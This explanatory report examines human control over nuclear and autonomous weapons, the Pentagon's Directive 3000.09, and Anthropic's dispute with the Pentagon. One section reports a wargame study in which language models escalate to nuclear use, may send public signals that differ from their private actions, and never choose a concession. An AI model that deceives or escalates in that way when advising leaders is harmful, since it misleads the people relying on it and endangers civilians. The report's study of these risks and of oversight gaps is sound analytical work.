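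Yarynich thought it was stupid to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. He was right about deterrence, but even a secret system could reassure Soviet leaders. A false reading was a more serious danger than the secrecy. Once leaders had switched the system on, a mistaken report of explosions combined with a communications failure could have left the launch decision to a few frightened officers underground.

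### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed government says that it wants a computer to decide on a launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

In a joint 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than most later ones because "informing" could cover the systems that warn a leader that an attack is under way.

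China and the United States first took a shared position on human control of nuclear weapons use in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both men saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The shared position covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information on which that decision is based.

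A month later the United States put a similar principle into law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of the safeguards it lists is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. Under that principle, people must still act to carry out a president's decision. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. The text is weaker than that, because it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and sets no penalty. It also assumes that the president makes the decision, without saying how much of the advice may come from software.

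In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention nuclear weapons, but the channel could still help with incidents involving them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

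Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen that November, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but he described their agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version would not cover a single drone strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to settle which version is right.

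Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war "must never be fought". The declaration promised talks on nuclear risks but gave no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have readily disavowed launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Disavowing it was easy partly because they give up no capability they say they want, and other governments have no good way to check whether they have kept their word.

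### AI in warning and planning

A rule about the launch decision still allows AI to be used in most of the work leading up to it. The same section of the US defence act that protects "positive human actions" also says AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her and two experts who want more specific limits.

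Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and warns a president that 200 missiles will land in 12 minutes. Other software drafts three responses. The president picks one, and officers enter their codes, which show only that they received a valid order. Every promise about the launch decision has been kept, even if the warning came from a software fault and the drafted responses left out the option of waiting.

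AI software in early warning might recognise a false alarm that tired operators would miss, and a faster warning gives leaders more time to think. Banning it could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. A better safeguard would be a second warning source that doesn't share the first one's data or software, along with people who have the time and authority to say when the two disagree.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the two experts, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the phrase for different amounts of automation. He also proposes a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson, the other expert, would require a person to authorise any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither proposal has official endorsement. Both deal with events before a launch order, when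 a malfunctioning program could convince one side that the other had started a war.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If leaders ask language models for advice in a crisis, it matters what the models tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

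On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In a small share of turns, the simulation represented an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and disclosed this only to that model.

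Payne gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on only three events. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 14 per cent is two cases and 7 per cent is one. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the simulated accident turned a lesser choice into all-out war, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The first column may overstate nuclear use, because a threat of a strategic strike ranks above tactical use. A model that went straight to the threat would count as having passed the tactical level without firing anything.

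GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. At most, models returned to the starting position.

The game may have encouraged this. It had winners and losers, one of the two leaders was designed to be risk-tolerant, and the accidents only made things worse. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. No people played the same game, so the results do not show whether they would have been more restrained.

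Jensen and his colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI ran a simpler test on eight models. They used multiple-choice questions about 76 nuclear crises, along with others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked each question five times. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, though models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from different ways of counting. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate in Jensen's study, would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games if each turn were independent, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models, the way Payne ranks threats, and the pressure of a long contest.

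The benchmark also gives a reason to be careful with Payne's numbers. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option at least once. Payne's 21 games could easily have gone differently on a second run. This instability is also a problem for a leader seeking advice, since identical requests might produce different recommendations.

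### Which of these devices would suit a cheap drone

Some nuclear safeguards would be easy to put on conventional weapons. A coded lock needs little more than the computer that a guided drone already carries, and it would make a captured or stolen drone much harder to use. Adding a $10 part to each of the 1.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine made in 2024 would have cost $15 million, which is not much for an army at war.

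The larger problem would be failed missions. If the lock wrongly blocked 2 per cent of launches, an army using all 1.5 million drones would lose 30,000 attacks. The army would also have to deliver the right codes to thousands of small units near the front and keep those codes from the enemy. Countries accept such burdens for nuclear weapons because they have relatively few of them and hope never to use any. A drone crew under fire uses its weapons every day, so it has a strong reason to keep the code taped to the controller for quick access.

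The two-person rule would be even more burdensome, because armies want drones partly to reduce the number of people they need, and requiring a second person for each small drone would cancel much of that reduction. An army could instead have two officers unlock a batch of drones for a particular area and a few hours. If the drones could reliably determine their location, this would prevent a soldier from launching them somewhere else, but the person or software guiding each drone would still choose its target.

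A distinctive arming signal would be a cheap way to reduce accidents. On the SWORDS robot, a loose wire and a broken solder joint caused uncommanded movements. An arming signal could have been an extra safeguard against an electrical fault firing the gun, though it would not have stopped the turret from swinging round.

None of these devices would have saved the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot operators would have entered the code if they had time. A code entered at launch also could not control a drone that selects its target an hour later without a radio link. To approve the target itself, a person has to see it and send the code while the drone is in flight, and an enemy can jam that signal. A jammed drone must then either attack without approval or abandon the attack, which is the same choice between "always" and "never".

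For a missile-carrying jet drone such as the YFQ-42A, giving up the shot may be acceptable, since the Air Force plans to fly it alongside crewed fighters that can fire instead. The case for requiring a code is even stronger for police robots. A police force might use one to kill once in a decade, usually with the suspect cornered and a commander on the scene. Requiring two officers to enter separate codes would add perhaps a minute, and the lock would cost little relative to the force's budget.

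## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies much earlier in a weapon's life than a coded lock, which stops a weapon from arming until the right people act. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before engineers begin formal development and again before troops receive them. Some later changes restart this approval process, which makes the directive the main American rule on how far a weapon may depart from its original design scope.

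Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a new version in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update since 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to how the policy works.

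The directive only sets out when a weapon needs an extra review, and neither forbids nor permits any particular kind, according to Lawfare, a website on national-security law. People often mistake it for a ban. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, recalls in War on the Rocks that many officials thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the military was hoarding killer robots.

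### Who has to choose the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can stop, which are termed "operator-supervised" in the directive. For example, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous in this sense, although its crew can abort a shot.

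A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may do everything else, including steering the weapon to impact. A specific target group has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. The Pentagon added this explanation in 2023, and it clarifies what counts as selecting a target, which Ukraine's policy on human approval leaves open. An operator who picks out a convoy has selected a target, but one who sends a drone to attack any military truck along a stretch of road has not.

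A weapon's category depends on what people intend as well as what the machine can do, so a drone whose software could choose its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if nobody means to use it that way. The definition of semi-autonomous also covers missiles that look for their target after launch, as long as crews follow tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only what the operator selected. A crew that fired the same missile, unaltered, into a crowded sky in the hope that it would find something would arguably be using it as an autonomous weapon.

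### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central rule requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander who understands what a weapon is likely to do in an area might exercise enough judgment by deciding to send it there.

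Under other, more specific provisions, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit its technology and data.

The directive also requires engineers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never firing. Designers of nuclear weapons face the same conflict, because the weapons must always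 work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. The directive leaves the acceptable level of failure to the people who review each weapon.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct both senior reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

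Before formal development, the reviewers mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that it can resist tampering and hacking. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that developers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, that lawyers have finished their review, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

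Most weapons with some autonomy never go through either review, because the directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets;
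- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

The exemption for defending bases probably covers Patriot's automatic mode, which crews need against fast ballistic missiles. But in Hawley's account, that mode was on when a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot in 2003, so an exempt weapon can still be dangerous. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review, and Pentagon purchasing rules must require officials to document why an exemption applies.

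In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about one.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is shorter than its replacement and in a few places stricter.

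| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link on an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon | The weapon must not select new targets by itself | No equivalent rule, but an intended autonomous mode ends the exemption from review |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Must not select people as targets | May select only materiel, and may now also defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
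| Testing after a change | Required for any change | "Appropriate" testing, with the Pentagon's test office directing much of it |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that engineers can do it quickly |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

For small drones, the most important rule dropped from the 2012 text is the one on lost radio links. It specified what a drone's software must not do when an enemy jammed the signal. Under the 2023 text, engineers have to ask whether the drone has a mode in which it is intended to be autonomous. A drone designed to pick a new target whenever it loses contact has such a mode, and both versions would require a senior review. But the 2023 test is easier to dispute because it depends on intent rather than on what the software does.

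The new text also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definitions, but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### What counts as a change

The provisions on modified weapons come closest to addressing machines that operate outside their original design. Under paragraph 1.2.c(1), a non-autonomous weapon needs both senior reviews if a modification makes it autonomous. Under paragraph 1.2.c(2), a new version of an approved autonomous weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" and the difference takes it outside what officials approved. Paragraphs 4.1.a and 4.1.b repeat these rules in the guidelines for reviewers, and 4.1.b confirms that a modified weapon can still qualify for an exemption.

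A weapon can also leave its approved scope because people use it differently. Paragraph 2.12 therefore requires combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing and approval. Under 2.12.c, they must also make sure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A commander could break this rule without changing any software, for example by using a gun meant to defend a base against rockets in automatic mode during an offensive.

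Section 3.c requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon has passed its first operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new "operating states". A drone might have four states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. If an update lets it go straight from tracking to attacking, the way it moves between states has changed, and the test office may require a new operational test of the whole system.

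But suppose engineers retrain the drone to recognise trucks as well as tanks. It still goes through the same four states in the same order. The update needs some testing, but it does not meet the condition that section 3.c links to a full retest, even though the drone may now attack vehicles it used to ignore. The test office could still ask for more testing, although recent cuts have left it with fewer staff.

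The directive doesn't say how large a difference must be to count as substantial. The service or agency developing the weapon has to submit it for review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon advises on whether a review is necessary, but only when someone asks. Before the directive was rewritten in 2023, Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed a list of new features that would trigger another review, but the 2023 text doesn't include one.

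### Four changes put through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process if an earlier approval covers it, if people will use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or if it fits any of the other exemptions. Otherwise, it needs both reviews.

If soldiers fit a remotely fired rifle to a robot built to look under cars, the robot becomes subject to the directive, which covers armed platforms, including remotely operated ones. The operator still picks every target, so the robot is at most semi-autonomous and does not need a senior review. It does need a legal review and safety testing, which took two years for the Army's SWORDS robot. A unit that improvised a weapon, as American soldiers in Iraq reportedly did with MARCbots, would be ignoring those requirements.

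Suppose the operator of a guided drone has to mark a vehicle as its target, and a software update then lets the drone choose among the vehicles in an area. The airframe and explosive stay the same, but the drone is now autonomous because "vehicles in this area" is a class of target, not a specific group. It is lethal and isn't defending anything, so no exemption applies and it needs both reviews. The directive is most useful in cases like this, because it requires review of a change that an inspector looking at the drone might never notice.

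The timing of the first senior review is less clear. It must come before formal development, which for smaller programmes begins after a preliminary design review. A team making a quick software update might never hold a preliminary design review, and could argue that the first senior review never came due. The drone would still need the second review before troops could use it in operations.

In the third case, officials approved an autonomous weapon for attacking air-defence radars, and the military now wants it to attack supply trucks. Targets are on the list in paragraph 1.2.c(2), so this change should require both reviews again. But if the original approval covered attacks on "military vehicles", a programme manager could say that trucks were already included. Broad wording saves time on harmless updates, but it also lets a weapon's list of targets grow without review. Outsiders cannot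 check how officials word their approvals. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through it.

Finally, a program might only recommend targets to an officer, who then orders a strike. Such a program does not need a senior review. If it is separate from any weapon, the directive does not apply to it. If it is part of a weapon, the directive allows it because semi-autonomous weapons may suggest and rank targets.

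This is the least satisfactory of the four results. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to disagree with their software's label. An officer who approves nearly every recommendation in ten seconds is in a similar position, though the records would show that a person selected each target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that "operator control is retained" over the choice of target, and a strict reviewer could decide that ten seconds is too short for that. But the senior reviewers are unlikely to consider the question, because a program that its developers have classed as semi-autonomous does not go to them.

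### Where the directive does not reach

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the Pentagon doesn't have to review every camera drone and cargo robot it buys. But the directive also doesn't require anyone to ask how easily someone could arm these machines later. Arming one may take very little work if it has a common interface.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to the military hacking agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. But it does require weapons with autonomous functions to be protected against tampering and to go through repeated cybersecurity tests.

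The second review is due before "fielding", which the glossary defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". This exemption makes sense on a closed range, because reviewers need results from test firings before they can approve a weapon. It is less clear how the rule applies when an army tries out a weapon in a war, as Ukraine reportedly did when it sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines in a one-off test. A similar American attack would probably count as operational use, even if the commander called it an experiment, because the definition of fielding expressly includes prototypes that troops use in operations.

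There is also a good reason to require fast reprogramming. If a drone starts mistaking buses for armoured vehicles, engineers should be able to correct it quickly, and reviewers must see evidence that they can before the drone is fielded. But engineers who can remove a target from the software in an afternoon can probably add one just as fast, and three senior officials are unlikely to review the change at that speed. The directive relies on people to stop and ask for approval. It does not require an interlock that would block any new target list until the right officials had signed it. Such an interlock would keep most of the benefit of fast corrections, because engineers could still remove targets quickly.

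### The case for a flexible policy

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that attack without meaningful human control, wants binding law in place of policies like this one. The directive's text supports some of its case. The Defense Department itself decides whether a weapon it wants allows enough human judgment, and its deputy secretary can waive the reviews or sign a new directive. The policy applies only to that department, so it would not cover a CIA programme like the early armed Predator flights or a police force like the one in Dallas.

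Horowitz answers mainly by pointing to Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between drones and their pilots. He argues that the war has shown that AI-enabled weapons are both useful and necessary. A rule that a person must approve each target would make such a drone useless whenever the link failed. It would also rule out the automatic missile defences that navies and armies have used for decades. The directive lets officials accept autonomy in those cases and refuse it in others.

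That is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot. It does not justify keeping the standard so vague, or keeping the public from knowing how often officials have applied it. An allied government, or a member of Congress without access to the reviews, cannot tell whether the process is careful or a formality.

Several analysts have favoured repairing the directive without changing its structure. CSIS reported in 2022 that the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress had set up, both saw no need for a broad rewrite. The directive clearly needed some repairs, though, because the old text still required approval from an official whose post no longer existed. Tan (2026) takes a similar view of the 2023 version in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous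 weapons" means.

### The order to rewrite it

Trump ordered the latest update to Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until 3 September to issue the new version, and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the Pentagon had never before had to revise the policy on a fixed schedule.

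The memorandum contains arguments for both a looser and a stricter directive. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Commanders remain accountable for how they use AI. Contracts must prevent suppliers from materially changing an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which could help keep weapons within their approved scope.

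Yearly reviews could help the directive keep up with new technology, such as AI agents that no one had built in 2012. They also give each defence secretary a regular chance to relax it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order put the relatively obscure directive at the centre of a Washington debate over whether the safeguards on military AI were adequate.

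Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in the Marine Corps, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to question the 90-day schedule. According to DefenseScoop, he doubted that the Pentagon had analysed how a rewrite might increase the risk to its own troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a country hosting American forces might respond by closing its bases or airspace to them. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

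His point about deliberate deception is persuasive even for people who care mainly about winning wars. The 2023 directive requires testing against an enemy who adapts, and testers would have less time for this if the Pentagon shortened the process.

### A doctrine that anticipates full autonomy

In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how US forces decide what to attack, without announcing it publicly. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and its adversaries' progress may require the US to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

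The chapter describes what the military may need later and does not authorise any particular weapon. Directive 3000.09 has allowed autonomous weapons, subject to review, since 2012, so the doctrine changes less than it might seem to. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. In practice, it may affect what the services ask industry to build.

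A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The directive requires neither, so the Pentagon could abandon what it says is its current practice without changing any rule. The document is unclassified but not public, and the only version available to outsiders dates from 2018.

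### Fewer repeat reviews for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that stop enemy drones. Many of these weapons defend bases and attack only equipment, so they can qualify for an exemption from senior review. Ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks on exempt weapons.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the new limits on safety and legal reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials must give interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send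 it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The Pentagon said the memo did not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

Much of this is sensible. When two services test the same jammer for the same job, they waste time while drones fly over American bases. The rule also still requires a new review when something has changed, which is the most important reason for one.

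The weakness is that someone has to suspect a change creates new risk before ordering the safety review that could confirm it. For example, a software update that helps a gun recognise smaller drones might also make it more likely to fire at birds or a light aircraft. The new incentives also favour approval, since officials have to justify a refusal in writing and commanders must weigh the danger of delay.

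Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under this version officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help across the Pentagon's drone programmes, and a line about that lawyer's office helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may be purely administrative.

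### Who would do the checking

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's programme for "responsible AI", which is understaffed. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed the programme. The Pentagon had told auditors of 378 uses of AI across the department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that in February the office responsible for the programme had filled 3 of its 10 posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were still incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter.

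GAO also questioned officials working on 10 AI projects, including some for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

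Identifying risks is a good sign, since a team that found none might not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that a monitoring system is in place, since they would rely on it to notice the weapon being used in a new environment or on new data. But the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because 10 projects are a small part of 378, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, also pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding in the way a department instruction is.

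The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them. The shortage may not be fixed soon, because officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

### A command that would both buy weapons and use them

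While that office was short of staff, Hegseth was planning a much larger organisation to put drones into service. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

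Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and keep adapting them. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

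Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and Air Force use to develop and buy equipment. The 2023 directive mostly separates those powers from command in the field. The services design and test weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders make sure that nobody uses or modifies the weapons in ways that weren't approved. The new commander could be responsible for both sets of duties.

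The arrangement has a precedent, because the directive already gives Special Operations Command, itself a combatant command, the same duties as the services to design and test weapons and submit them for review. The arrangement could also make weapons safer, because the people who saw a drone make a mistake would have the authority to get it fixed. But the commander who most wanted a drone to attack a new kind of target would also decide whether the change was substantial enough to send to senior review. The 2023 text does not list the new command among the organisations that must submit weapons for review, so the Pentagon would have to add it.

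## Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can change it on its own. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to keep a limit that the Pentagon could not change alone. Its terms for selling Claude ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two have been in court since.

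### How Claude came into military use

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

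Unlike a missile, Claude is a general-purpose model with no original design scope. The nearest equivalent was Anthropic's usage policy, which listed applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The version for military customers was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

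In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's role also includes taking part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

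Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

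The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the label formal, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

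The Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude also played some part in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Neither report makes clear what Claude did.

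### Who should decide

In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" by adding restrictions that went beyond the law. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at a think tank aligned with Trump makes the same case more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on.

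The Pentagon's best evidence of an attempted veto comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility and found no other evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operations. Allowing exceptions is more generous than a flat ban, but it gives the company a say in an attack if an officer has to call for one while the attack is under way.

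Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said he based his proposals on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. His argument about surveillance was partly legal, because he thought AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address.

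Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. This complicates the argument about reliability, which should no longer apply once a model passes good enough tests, because an objection based on values might apply indefinitely. The Pentagon could fairly ask which objection would govern the contract in five years.

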